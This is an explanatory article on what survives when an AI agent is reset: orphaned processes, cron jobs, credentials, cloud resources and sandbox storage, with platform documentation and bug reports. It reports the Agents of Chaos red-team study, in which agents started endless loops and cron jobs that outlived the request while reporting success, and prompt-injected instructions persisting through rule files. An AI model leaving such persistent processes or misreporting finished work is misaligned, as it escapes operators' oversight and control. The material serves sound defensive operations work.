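# Revoking credentials and removing processes and cloud resources when an AI agent is reset

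## What a reset of an AI agent clears and what it leaves running

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or the control interface of a cloud provider. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents more briefly as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it. Resetting an agent means ending its current run so that the next one starts without what the earlier run accumulated.

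How much of that accumulation a reset clears depends on where it is, and much of it may be outside the agent. A program the agent started, a job it scheduled, a key it obtained or a server it rented can remain active for months after the conversation ends.

### The context window and why operators clear it

The model by itself only produces text, and the software around it carries out actions. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on agent memory, describes this process as a cycle. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the software intercepts the request and runs the file operation or shell command. It then appends the result to the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. The model uses the longer window to produce its next step, and the cycle repeats.

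In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the context window holds every message, every file the agent has read and the output of every command. A single debugging session can add tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), according to Anthropic's *best practices* guide.

The agent's context window holds a record of what the agent did, but the effects exist outside it. If an agent rents a server, a line such as "server created" enters the window. Clearing the window deletes that line, but the cloud provider keeps running the server and charging for it.

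Operators clear the context window mostly because models recall less accurately as it fills, which Anthropic calls context rot, and because failed attempts pile up in it. Anthropic advises users to start a new session once they have corrected the agent more than twice on the same issue. It says a clean session with a better prompt nearly always does better than a long one full of corrections, but it bases this on experience with its own product and gives no figures.

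An operator may also reset an agent for safety reasons. A web page or email that the agent reads may contain text written to steer it, an attack known as prompt injection, and that text then sits in the context window beside the operator's instructions. The agent may also have picked up a goal or habit during the run, such as a side project or a shortcut that happened to work once. Clearing the window removes injected text, goals and habits that exist only there.

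Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, that designers usually assume an agent takes a task, uses its tools, returns an answer and then discards everything it learned. This assumption is convenient because designers then need to check only one run at a time, to see whether the prompt is clean and whether someone authorised the tool calls. Once anything survives the run and can shape or authorise a later action, checking one run is no longer enough.

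### How far different resets reach

Similar-sounding commands reset different things. In Claude Code, `/clear`, also available as `/reset` and `/new`, starts a conversation with empty context. According to Anthropic's documentation, the old conversation stays on disk and the user can resume it. Claude Code's rewind function restores only the files that the agent changed with its editing tools. It does not undo changes that the agent made through shell commands or that other programs made.

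Anthropic's *interactive mode* page explains that Claude Code stops background commands when the program exits, but that they keep running if the user sends the session to the background instead. Scheduled tasks that belong to a session stop firing when the session ends, and recurring ones expire after seven days to limit how long a forgotten loop can run, according to Anthropic's *scheduled tasks* page. If the user resumes the session, most of the unexpired tasks resume too. Tasks that the user sets up in Anthropic's cloud keep working even when the user's computer is off, according to Anthropic's *web scheduled tasks* page.

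Wiping the whole device clears more but takes longer. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a paper on training agents to operate phones, reports that reinstalling a phone's system takes several minutes, which is too long to do after every task. The researchers' software instead returns to the home screen, so changed files and clipboard contents carry over to the next task. The researchers do a full reset only occasionally, and even that cannot remove a post the agent has made on social media.

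### Kinds of leftover

An agent's footprint is everything it created or changed outside its context window. A leftover is any part of that footprint that still exists or works after a reset.

Some of what a reset leaves behind keeps acting on its own. A process is a running program, such as a test suite that the agent launched and never stopped. It is orphaned if the program that launched it has ended. *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a bug report from a user of the code editor Cursor, describes several test programs that kept the processor busy after the user had closed the editor. A background service is a process that the operating system manages, often starting it with the machine and restarting it after a crash. A small web server that the agent registered to start with the machine would start again after a reboot. A scheduled job is a command that a scheduler, usually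 cron on Unix-like systems, runs at set times, such as a backup every night at two. A webhook is a standing request for another service to send a message to a given address whenever some event occurs. For example, a code-hosting site can notify a script of each change to a project.

Credentials do nothing by themselves but let whoever holds them act:

- An API key is a string that a program presents to a service to prove who is calling. Many have no expiry date, so a key that the agent saved in a settings file may still work years later.
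- An access token does a similar job for a limited time, often about an hour, and often for a narrower set of actions, such as reading one person's calendar.
- A refresh token is what a program exchanges for new access tokens. With one, a process can renew its access to that calendar long after the first access token has expired.
- A signing key produces digital signatures that other systems check. A copy of a company's release key lets its holder sign software that customers' computers will accept as the company's own.

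The rest exist until someone removes them. A user account is an identity at a service with its own login and permissions, such as a mailbox the agent registered to receive confirmation emails. A virtual machine is a computer that a provider simulates on its own hardware and rents out, such as a server the agent created for one afternoon's test. Stored data includes files, databases, backups and the agent's own notes. A customer list the agent downloaded for one analysis stays readable to anyone who can open the folder.

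A reset can also leave unfinished operations behind. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists queued messages, reservations at a provider and records that cause a system to retry a failed operation. Researchers have given the subject little attention. Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded offer any mechanism for rolling state back. They also found that researchers mostly treat credentials as settings, and that almost no work addresses retiring a token once the permission behind it has lapsed.

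### An example: the website monitor

Suppose an operator asks an agent to watch a company's website and report outages. The agent writes a shell loop, a short script that requests the home page every minute, and starts it on the operator's machine. It adds a cron entry that restarts the loop if it has stopped. It creates an access key for the company's cloud account so the script can send alerts through the provider's messaging service. To test the site from outside the office, it rents a small server and creates a DNS record that points the name monitor.example.com to that server. Finally, it sets up a webhook so the company's hosting service notifies the server whenever staff publish a new version of the site.

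The agent has done what the operator asked. A week later the operator resets it and gives it other work.

| Leftover | What it can still do | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell loop | Request the page every minute and send alerts that nobody expects | The user it runs as, or the machine's administrator |
| Cron entry | Start the loop again after someone has stopped it | The same user or administrator |
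| Access key | Authorise anything its permissions cover, from any computer that has a copy | An administrator of the cloud account |
| Small server | Run, accept connections and add to the bill | An administrator of the cloud account |
| DNS record | Direct traffic for monitor.example.com to the server's address, whoever holds that address | Whoever manages the company's domain |
| Webhook | Send a message to the server at every new version | An administrator of the hosting service |

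The six depend on one another, so the order of removal matters. If the operator stops the loop but overlooks the cron entry, cron restarts the loop within minutes. Revoking the key makes the alerts fail, but the loop keeps running. People tend to forget the DNS record. If the administrator deletes the server and leaves the record, the provider may later assign the same address to another customer, who then receives traffic meant for a name under the company's domain.

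There may also be nobody in the table who can see all six items, because the machine, the cloud account, the domain and the hosting service may each have a different administrator. The agent had the full list in its context window, but the reset deleted it. Unless the agent also saved the list elsewhere, someone has to compile a new one from the systems themselves.

### Stop, revoke, delete, hand over, verify

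Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, explain that an agent is harder to end than an ordinary program because it may have tool calls under way and hold tokens that others delegated to it. They propose that the controlling software cancel the calls, revoke the tokens, close the sessions and write a final entry in an audit log of the agent's actions, which the agent cannot edit. If the software cannot cancel a call, it should record a plan for dealing with the consequences. This is a good rule for shutdown, but it helps less with a server or DNS record that the agent finished creating a week earlier.

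A complete reset of an AI agent may include stopping, revoking and deleting. Stopping ends the processes, services and schedules that are still active. Revoking a credential makes it stop working before it would have expired. Deleting removes machines, records, accounts and data that nobody needs. Stopping and deleting together are called teardown.

Anything that somebody still needs should be handed over. The company may well want to keep its monitor, and a named employee should then take over the server and the DNS record, with a new key replacing the agent's. Shared work needs the same care. Zhu and Wang describe a remote worker program that serves two separate authorisations. If the operator withdraws one and deletes the worker, legitimate work under the other stops too.

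The last of the five steps, verifying, is easy to skip because the earlier steps all produce reassuring messages. Zhu and Wang explain that an acknowledged cancellation shows only that some system accepted or attempted the request, the exit of a process shows only that one process ended, and revoking a token shows only that a service no longer accepts that token. Even after all three, a worker at another provider may still act on a message that a queue there accepted earlier.

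How many of the five apply depends on what the agent did. An agent that only read files and answered questions may need only its context window cleared.

### Revoking a credential and deprovisioning an identity

Of the five, revoking is the easiest for operators to mistake for the whole job. A credential belongs to an identity: an account or registration with its own permissions and entries on other systems' access lists. Revoking the credential leaves all of that in place. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, calls a compromised identity in this condition "a dormant but persistent threat". Anyone who can still get a new credential for it regains its old permissions.

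Deprovisioning removes the identity itself. According to South, this starts in a company's identity provider, the central system that verifies the identity of people and programs for the company's other applications. An administrator deletes the agent's identity there, ideally with the delete command of SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across many systems, which also invalidates the associated credentials. The identity provider then notifies every connected system, and each removes the agent from its access lists. Finally, the company transfers or shuts down whatever the agent owned. South writes that if the process fails, it leaves a persistent backdoor and data that an attacker can exploit.

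Parts of this were still planned when the paper came out in October 2025. For example, the SCIM extension for agents was a draft. South also calls revocation largely unsolved when agents delegate authority to other agents through tokens that work without contacting the issuer, because there is no clear way to pass the revocation down the chain.

In the monitoring example, revoking the access key disables only that key. If the agent had its own identity in the cloud account, with permission to create keys, the identity can still be used to create new ones until it is deprovisioned. Neither step stops the shell loop running on the operator's machine.

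### Why leftovers matter for safety

The most obvious cost is the server's hourly bill, which continues even if nobody reads its reports. Leftover servers and keys also widen the attack surface, the set of places where an intruder can try to get in. Nobody installs security updates on a forgotten server, and anyone who steals a forgotten key gets the same access the agent had.

A problem more particular to agents is that an old task or goal can return in a run that was meant to start fresh. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left coding agents in a simulated world for thirty hours. They reset the session and the world every hour but kept the agents' files, and the agents rarely deleted anything they had written there. In later tests, performance improved when the researchers removed a false belief that an agent had acquired during those hours and that the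 hourly resets had left in place.

Coding agents load rule files, such as AGENTS.md, in full before a run begins, according to *Memorix*. If an operator resets an agent because a web page injected an instruction into it, but the agent has already copied that instruction into a rule file, the new run will start with the instruction in its context window.

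## Background processes and scheduled jobs left on ordinary machines

The website monitor was invented, but researchers have recorded real agents leaving similar loops and scheduled jobs on servers. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study, led by researchers at Northeastern University, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents fail.

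The six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat channels, stored notes, a command line and a scheduler. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine on the cloud provider Fly.io. The machines ran around the clock and kept up to 20 gigabytes of files each. The agents could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and people talked to them by email and on Discord, a chat service. Bau Lab's *Memory Dashboard* (2026), an online record of three agents' notes, covers 22 days of February 2026, which presumably include the set-up.

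### Two endless loops and a scheduled job

In one of the study's eleven cases, the researchers tested four times whether someone who did not own the agents could draw them into endless work.

In the first, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one recent change, waited about three minutes, declared the files stable and stopped. The researchers then asked Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and to watch that same file for staleness. This task had no natural end, because every check changed the file Ash was checking. Ash started two shell scripts in the background, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced "Setup Complete!" Both scripts were loops with no stopping condition.

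When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash said they would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to kill later. It left the two existing loops running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

The third attempt, a conversation between Ash and Flux about their projects, ended without intervention after about six minutes. In the fourth, a researcher told the two agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. Flux also set up a cron job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. According to Shapira and colleagues, the agents reported success each time and moved on, so a short chat request became a permanent change on the owner's server.

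Flux's job may not have been in the Linux scheduler. Elsewhere in the paper, "cron job" means a task in OpenClaw's own scheduler. If Flux used that scheduler, an owner who checked only the Linux list would not have found the job.

The case shows that simple requests can leave such processes and jobs behind, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues write that they did not set out to estimate failure rates, because a single counterexample is enough to prove a weakness. The participants were trying to break the agents and designed these requests to cause loops, and the paper does not count the requests that left nothing running. Other observations in the paper suggest that the agents would leave fewer schedules in normal use. The agents very rarely scheduled work unless a person told them to, and OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to fire during the study.

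### How Linux ends a program and why its children survive

Every process on a Linux machine has a number and a parent, the process that started it. When an agent tests a software project, its controlling software typically starts a shell, the shell starts a package manager such as npm, and the package manager starts the test program. This creates a chain of four processes, of which only the last does the testing.

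A process ends when its program finishes or when it receives certain signals. A signal is a numbered message that the kernel, the core of the operating system, delivers to a process. SIGTERM requests an orderly end, and a program can save its work before exiting or ignore the request. No program can ignore SIGKILL, which makes the kernel end the process immediately, before the program can save files or stop its child processes.

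A signal to a process number reaches only that process. If the agent's software sends SIGTERM to the shell, the shell ends, but npm and the test program keep running. The kernel then assigns npm a new parent, usually process 1, called init, which is the first process to start when the machine boots. On most Linux systems init is systemd, and on macOS it is launchd. Engineers call this reassignment adoption. The new parent only waits for the process to end and then collects its exit status.

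A finished process stays in the system's list as a "zombie" until a parent process collects its exit status. It runs no code, and killing it has no effect. In *Terminal Segmentation Faults Create Zombie Processes*, a Cursor user tried SIGKILL on one and found it still listed under process 1. An operator looking for leftover processes can usually ignore zombies, unless there are enough to fill the process table.

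The sender can end several processes together by signaling their process group, a set of processes that share a group number. A shell in a terminal window gives each command line its own group, and pressing Ctrl-C sends an interrupt to the whole foreground group, so it normally ends both npm and the test program. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose stop command sends SIGTERM to the entire group, waits five seconds, and sends SIGKILL if the process is still running. Stopping a web development server this way also stops the file watchers it started.

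However, a child process can leave its group, and signals sent to that group then no longer reach it. The `setsid` command starts a program in a new session, with a new group and no terminal, and many server programs do the same when they move to the background. The `nohup` command makes a program ignore the hangup signal it would receive when its terminal closes. Developers use both commands to keep long jobs running after a dropped connection, and an agent may do the same.

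### Orphans from desktop coding tools

Users of Cursor and of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, have reported many processes that outlived the agent session. In the simplest demonstration, *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled*, the user asked the agent to run `sleep 300`, a command that does nothing for five minutes, and then pressed the stop button. The command kept running, with systemd as its new parent.

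Test programs cause more trouble because some never finish. In *Possible memory leak with test command?*, a Cursor user found test runs still in memory after the conversations were over. Cursor replied, "This is a known issue", and explained that the agent's background terminal processes do not shut down properly after a session. The project's usual test command stayed open to watch for file changes, so the user gave the agent a second command that ran the tests once and exited. After that, no test runs stayed in memory.

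The four leftover test programs in *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes* ran for between 19 and more than 25 hours on a Linux system inside Windows. According to the reply, the cause was the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Cursor runs an agent's commands. The sandbox's wrapper program can hang while starting, and when the agent tries again, Cursor does not clean up the earlier attempt. The suggested workaround was an older terminal tool, which leaves no orphaned processes but lacks the sandbox's protection.

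The other common leftovers are tool servers, small programs that give an agent access to something such as a database, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced. Coding tools often start a new set for each window or conversation. In *MCP Process Leak / Orphaned Children on Restart*, Aniket_B counted seven orphans after restarting Cursor once and 42 after the fifth restart. In *[Bug] All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends*, an Antigravity user reports 1,706 leftover copies of one database server after about eleven days. The user's diagnosis matches the mechanism above: Antigravity started a shell, which started npm, which started the server, and Antigravity then exited without signalling the group. Killing the orphans freed about 28 gigabytes of swap space, which is disk space the system uses when memory runs short.

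A process can keep running after it receives a shutdown signal. *Private Workers accumulate without cleanup, leaking MCP server processes* describes a Linux machine with 75 background copies of Cursor's agent, called workers, and 526 tool-server processes. According to the log, workers had received the shutdown signal, but they were still running. A reply to the report explained that a worker can hang during shutdown and that Cursor starts a new one without force-killing the old one. Sending SIGKILL after a waiting period would have removed the hung worker, but its tool servers would have needed a separate signal.

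None of these Cursor threads records a fix.

| Cursor version | What kept running | Reply in the thread |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6.45 and 1.7.17 (September 2025) | A command after the user pressed stop | A promise to look into it, after which the thread closed |
| 2.2.44 (December 2025) | Test runs | Known issue, fix in progress |
| 2.6.22 (March 2026) | Tool servers | Known issue |
| 3.5.17 (May 2026) | Test runs | Known bug, under investigation |
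| 3.13.10 (July 2026) | Workers and tool servers | Confirmed bug, update to follow once a fix ships |

The causes differ, so Cursor may have repaired one fault while others remained. Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026) doesn't show whether Antigravity's faults were fixed, because it mostly gives only the number of fixes in each version, such as 18 in version 2.31.0 of 9 November. A report on the earlier version 2.3.1, *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, describes tests that Antigravity still listed as running after they had printed their final result. The stop button did nothing. The same problem occurred with three different models, so the user suspected the software around the model.

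A local tool server receives requests from the editor through a pipe, which closes when the editor exits. According to the reply in *MCP server process leak*, some developers have made their servers detect this and shut down. This doesn't help with servers that lack the check.

Clean-up can also end processes that a person started. In *Unexpected terminal killing*, closing Cursor's agent window ended the user's own terminals in another window open on the same folder. One user lost 28 terminals, each holding a long-running session, in four bursts in October 2026, and Cursor had no date for a fix. The manual remedies in these threads carry a similar risk. For example, `pkill -f 'bun test'` ends every process that has those words in its command line and that the user has permission to signal, including tests a person started by hand.

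### Whether command-line agents can stop their own tasks

Forum users report only what went wrong for them. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from Nankai and Tsinghua universities, directly tested the stop function in three command-line agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each run began in a fresh container with no internet access. For the stop test, a script replaced the language model and issued the agent's own tool calls, so the results concern the software and not a model's choices. The researchers did five runs per agent and judged each result by the container's state, including its list of processes, rather than by the tool's reply.

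- Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its table, but the process kept running with the init process as its parent.
- Codex CLI stopped the right task, by sending Ctrl-C to its terminal session.
- Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them, and its task numbers belonged to the wrapper shell and not to the program inside it.

The Claude Code result is the most worrying for a reset because anyone who read the tool's reply or its task table would have concluded that nothing was left. The cause is again the parent-and-child problem. Li and colleagues explain that a task number can refer to a wrapper instead of the process that does the work. They call for task numbers that cover a process and all its descendants, and for a stop function that verifies the result.

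The findings apply to the versions tested (Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0), and the researchers have notified the vendors. Five runs is a small sample, but each scripted run repeats the same steps, so chance affects the results less than in tests where a model decides what to do.

### Why schedules and services survive a reboot

Restarting a machine ends every process on it, including the orphans described above. Cron jobs and system services resume afterward because they are defined in files on disk.

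Cron starts at boot and reads a table of entries for each user and some system-wide tables. Deleting an entry prevents new starts but does not end a copy that is already running, so the operator of the website monitor has to delete the entry and then stop the loop.

The command `crontab -l` lists only one user's entries, so an operator has to run it for every account the agent could use and also check the machine-wide tables. The command `crontab -r` quickly deletes all of a user's entries, including any that people wrote. This is safe if the agent had its own user account, which is a good reason to give it one.

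Systemd starts a service from a unit file, which names the program to run and may set it to restart whenever it ends. If the operator kills the program by hand, systemd may start it again within seconds. Enabling the service adds a link that systemd follows at boot. `systemctl stop` ends the service until something starts it again, which for an enabled service may be the next boot. `systemctl disable` removes the link but leaves the program running. The operator needs to run both commands and should then delete the unit file. Systemd timers can also start services on a schedule, and they do not appear in cron's tables.

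Some agent software, such as OpenClaw, also keeps its own schedules, which neither `crontab` nor `systemctl` lists. Li and colleagues found that a scheduled task in Claude Code was still there after they resumed a session, though it did not fire within 200 seconds in a run without the interactive interface.

### Ending the whole tree

The user whose `sleep` command survived argued that Cursor should have put it in a control group, a Linux kernel feature for managing a set of processes together. A new process begins in its parent's control group and stays there even if it starts a new session or its parent dies. Since 2021 the kernel has had a single operation that sends SIGKILL to every process in a control group and any groups nested within it, including processes that start during the operation.

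A control group covers only processes started inside it. If the agent uses cron to run a script or the container software Docker to start a database, the new process is a child of that service and belongs to a different group. A process with administrator rights can also move between groups, and some agents in the *Agents of Chaos* study had such rights. Several of the bug reports involve macOS, which has no control groups.

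Systemd puts each service it manages in its own control group. When an operator stops a service, systemd by default sends SIGTERM to all the processes in the group, waits up to 90 seconds, and sends SIGKILL to any that remain. This gives the programs a chance to save their work, which the kernel's own kill operation does not. For this to work, the operator must run the agent as a service from the start and check the unit file's `KillMode` setting, because one option stops only the main process and leaves its children running.

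A container usually has its own process namespace, in which processes are numbered separately and the container's first program is process 1. When process 1 ends, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace, whatever its group or session. This is not guaranteed if the container shares the host's namespace. Docker may also restart the container if it is set to restart automatically, and the startup command may then launch the same background programs.

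All of these methods end processes but leave files in place, including any cron entry or unit file on the host and anything the agent wrote to a folder that the container shares with the host. Deleting the machine, as some hosted platforms do after each session, removes both the processes and the files on its own disk.

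## Disposable sandboxes in hosted agent platforms

Many companies run their agents on hosted platforms, which create a disposable sandbox, a machine used for one session and then deleted. Platforms differ in when they delete it, and many let files, or even running programs, carry over to a later session.

### How a session on Amazon's AgentCore starts and ends

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that hosts customers' agents. By default, it runs each session in a separate microVM, a small virtual machine with its own processor, memory and file system. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, the customer's application generates a session ID and sends it with the first request. AgentCore creates a microVM for that ID and sends later requests with the same ID to the same machine, so the agent can keep using the files there.

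A session is active while the agent answers a request, runs a command or does background work. Otherwise it is idle. AgentCore stops the session in any of four cases:

- The session has been idle for 15 minutes.
- The microVM has existed for eight hours.
- The customer's software calls an operation named StopRuntimeSession.
- Health checks show that the machine is faulty.

Customers can set both the idle timeout and the maximum lifetime to anything from one minute to eight hours. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*, each request restarts the idle timer, but nothing restarts the maximum lifetime timer. Termination can take up to 15 seconds. AgentCore then clears the machine's memory, and everything on the machine's own disk is lost.

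The eight-hour limit applies to the microVM. The session ID stays valid, and the next request that uses it starts a new microVM that can run for up to eight more hours. An operator who wants a clean start should therefore stop the old session and use a new ID. Operators who have fixed an agent's code need to do the same, because a running session keeps using the version it started with.

### Why deleting the machine is more thorough

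Deleting a virtual machine ends all the agent's processes inside it, so the platform doesn't need to list them and kill them one by one. The processes, the scheduler and the kernel exist only inside that machine, so they end together, and no process gets a signal it could ignore. Deleting the machine's disk also removes the cron tables and unit files that would have restarted the processes.

If the website monitor from the earlier example had run in a microVM, the shell loop and the cron entry would have ended with the session, without the operator having to know about them or remove them in the right order. The access key, the rented server, the DNS record and the webhook would have remained, because none of them was inside the microVM.

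### Files and programs that come back

A fresh machine is inconvenient for long projects because the agent has to download the code and install its packages again. Platforms therefore offer storage that outlasts the machine.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) announced a folder for each session, holding up to 1 gigabyte. AgentCore copies the folder to permanent storage while the agent works and restores it when a new microVM starts under the same session ID. It deletes the contents after 14 days without a request, or when the customer updates the agent's version.

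In an example from AWS's *File system configurations for AgentCore Runtime*, a coding agent keeps its project files and conversation history in the folder. The agent writes a calculator program, and the developer then stops the session and resumes it. On the new machine, the agent still has the program and the conversation in which it wrote it. This is useful for the developer, but an operator who stopped the session to remove an injected instruction would get the instruction back too.

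Customers can also attach their own file systems, which many sessions and agents may share. AgentCore doesn't delete these, even when the customer deletes the agent's whole deployment. A file that one agent left in a shared folder stays there for the others to read.

Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains that each Claude Code cloud session gets a fresh virtual machine. Before the first session in an environment, a script written by the user installs whatever the project needs. Anthropic then saves a copy of the disk, called a snapshot, and uses it for about seven days to start later sessions faster. The snapshot contains no running processes, and packages that the agent installs during its work don't carry over to other sessions.

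An agent's changes can still return through the repository, because every new session starts with a fresh copy of it. That copy includes rule files and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session). If an agent adds a hook and a colleague merges the change, later sessions will run it on their new machines.

E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, can preserve running programs as well. By default, it kills a sandbox and everything in it after five minutes. Customers can change the time limit or have E2B pause the sandbox instead, which saves the memory and all running processes. E2B keeps a paused sandbox indefinitely unless the customer sets an expiry. If automatic resumption is on, any request to one of the sandbox's web addresses wakes it, so a forgotten webhook could resume an old shell loop.

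### How other platforms delete sandboxes

OpenAI's hosted sandboxes receive regular keep-alive signals, even between the agent's turns. OpenAI may delete a sandbox after an hour without signals or activity, and customers can't change that period. Customers can remove a sandbox sooner by deleting the session. The deletion request can fail while setup or a task is still finishing, and the customer's software then has to retry. If an application closes the connection it uses to follow the agent's progress, the task is not canceled.

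In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for other companies' agents, a session goes idle when the work is done and waits for more input, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*. Deleting the session removes its history, sandbox and the files it produced. Memory stores, which later sessions may use, are separate and remain.

A customer has to interrupt a running Managed Agents session before deleting it. Interrupting the session does not end any workflow runs it has open, so Anthropic tells customers either to ask the agent to stop them or to wait until they finish. Asking the agent is a weak method if the operator is resetting it because it ignored instructions. The deletion may also succeed while a run is open, and the customer then receives no event reporting that the run has ended.

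Kubernetes is open-source software for running containers across many machines, and its Agent Sandbox project lets companies host agents themselves. Kubernetes' *Runtime API* describes an optional shutdown time, without which a sandbox never expires. At that time, Kubernetes deletes the running containers and their network service. By default, it keeps a record marked as expired that the operator can check afterwards. Disks may also remain. According to Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Sandbox storage*, deleting a sandbox detaches its disk but leaves the agent's files on it.

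| Platform | What ends the sandbox | What disappears | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore microVMs | 15 idle minutes, eight hours, a stop command or a failed health check | Processes, memory and the machine's own disk | Session storage for 14 idle days; attached file systems until the customer deletes them |
| OpenAI-hosted sandboxes | Deletion of the session, or possibly an hour without activity and signals | The workspace | Copies of output files that OpenAI published when a turn ended |
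| Claude Managed Agents | Deletion of the session | History, sandbox and the session's output files | Memory stores, credential vaults, skills, environments, agent definitions and uploaded files |
| E2B, default setting | The time limit | Everything in the sandbox | Nothing in the sandbox |
| E2B, pause setting | The time limit pauses it; only a kill command or a chosen expiry deletes it | Nothing while paused | Files, memory and running processes |
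| Kubernetes Agent Sandbox | The shutdown time, if set, or a delete command | Containers and their network service | An expired record by default; separately stored disks |

The table follows the companies' own documentation, which describes what should happen.

### A session that leaves a bucket and a key

Suppose an operator runs an agent on AgentCore with the default limits and asks it to chart some sales records and share the charts with an outside reporting tool. The agent's role, a set of cloud permissions that the operator chose, lets it create storage and access keys.

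1. At 10:00 the application sends the request with a new session ID, and AgentCore starts a microVM.
2. At 10:05 the agent has drawn the charts. It asks Amazon's storage service to create a bucket, a named container for files, and uploads the charts to it.
3. At 10:10 the agent asks Amazon's identity service for an access key that can read the bucket. It saves the key in a file on the microVM and also enters it in the reporting tool's settings.
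4. At 10:15 the agent reports that it has finished. Nobody sends another request, so at 10:30 AgentCore terminates the microVM.

The file with the key is now gone, as are the local charts and any program the agent left running. The bucket still exists because the storage service created it on its own machines, and the agent only sent the request from the microVM. The key also still works because the identity service has a record of it but no record of the session. The reporting tool can therefore keep reading the bucket with its copy of the key, as can anyone else who obtains that copy.

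The operator still has to revoke the key and find the bucket in the cloud account. A label would make the bucket easier to find. AWS's *Troubleshoot AgentCore Runtime* includes sample code that attaches the session ID to each file an agent stores.

Some platforms reduce the risk of copied secrets by keeping the real ones from the agent. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the agent's git commands use a limited credential, which a proxy outside the virtual machine exchanges for the user's real GitHub token. Codex cloud, OpenAI's hosted coding platform, makes the customer's secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. These measures protect only secrets that the operator supplied, so they would not cover the key in the example, which the agent created itself.

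### Sweeping up abandoned sandboxes

An application may let an agent keep working after the user closes the web page, so that the user can return to it later. If the user never returns, something else has to destroy the sandbox. Developers often use a reaper, a program that regularly looks for abandoned sandboxes and removes them.

TanStack's *Reaping & Retention* describes a reaper in TanStack's open-source tools for building AI applications. The reaper is only a function, so developers have to schedule it themselves. If they forget, it never runs and no warning appears.

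Each sweep handles up to 25 abandoned runs, one after another. If a run has passed its time limit, the reaper cancels it and destroys the sandbox. If the agent has finished, the reaper saves the transcript before destroying the sandbox. The reaper leaves a run alone if the agent is still working within the time limit or if the reaper cannot read the run's state.

TanStack's example uses a 30-minute limit and a sweep every minute. If the sweep ran only every 30 minutes, an abandoned sandbox could last almost an hour. A limit that is too short cancels real work, so TanStack recommends a one-hour limit if an agent's tasks can take 20 minutes.

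The reaper can fail too. If it saves the transcript but can't destroy the sandbox, it logs "reclaim-failed" and no later sweep tries again. The sandbox may keep running and adding to the bill, and the log entry is the only notice. The schedule can also break in one of TanStack's examples, where each sweep sets the alarm for the next. If a sweep crashed before setting the alarm, no more sweeps would run.

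A runtime limit enforced by the provider is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on the customer's scheduler. E2B, for example, lets a sandbox run continuously for at most 24 hours on its Pro plan and one hour on its Base plan.

### Sandboxes that stay awake

An idle limit works only if the platform can tell when a session is idle. AgentCore regularly checks the status of the agent's program. The reply "HealthyBusy" keeps the session alive, which long background jobs need, and "Healthy" lets the idle timer run. AWS describes a programming error in which the program reports the current time in every reply instead of the time its status last changed, so the session never appears to have been idle for long. Such sessions last until the eight-hour limit and can use up the customer's session quota.

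Rivet, which also hosts agents in virtual machines, counts any running process as activity. The machine sleeps only after everything in it has been inactive for 15 minutes. A forgotten test program that never exits, like the ones Cursor users reported, would keep the machine awake.

AWS's *Instances* describes a second kind of AgentCore machine for longer sessions, of up to 14 days. These are larger virtual machines in the customer's own cloud account. Stopping a session ends the machine but keeps its attached disks, and deleting the session removes both. The customer pays for these machines, but AWS hides them from the account's usual lists by default, so an operator looking for leftover machines could easily miss them.

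Claude Code's background sessions on the user's own computer are also meant to last. According to Anthropic, typing `/exit` in an open session only disconnects the terminal, and a repeating task continues on schedule. The user has to type `/stop` to end the session.

A sandbox may also keep running after the operator tries to stop it. According to AWS's *Stop a running session*, the StopRuntimeSession command terminates a session instantly. The command requires the session's ID, so AWS advises customers to track their active sessions. In *Runaway Agent Issue*, an AgentCore user describes an agent that received its own error message as a new prompt after every turn and so never finished. The user found no command that listed running sessions. StopRuntimeSession returned a message that the session was not found or had already ended, but the agent kept calling the language model. The episode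 lasted about 58 minutes and cost $72.67.

According to the user, AgentCore was trying to back up the session's storage before shutting the machine down, and the agent kept writing to that storage. This is plausible because AWS's documentation confirms AgentCore saves remaining data during shutdown. But this is a single user's account, and it doesn't show whether the eight-hour limit would have stopped the machine. AWS's sample code treats the same reply as a sign that the session is gone, so a clean-up script based on that code would have missed the running agent.

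The user finally stopped the loop by denying the agent's role permission to call the model, which took effect within a minute. This stopped the agent from choosing new actions, but a script it had already started could have kept running until AgentCore deleted the machine. The denial also broke every other session that used the same role, so the user recommends giving each agent deployment its own role.

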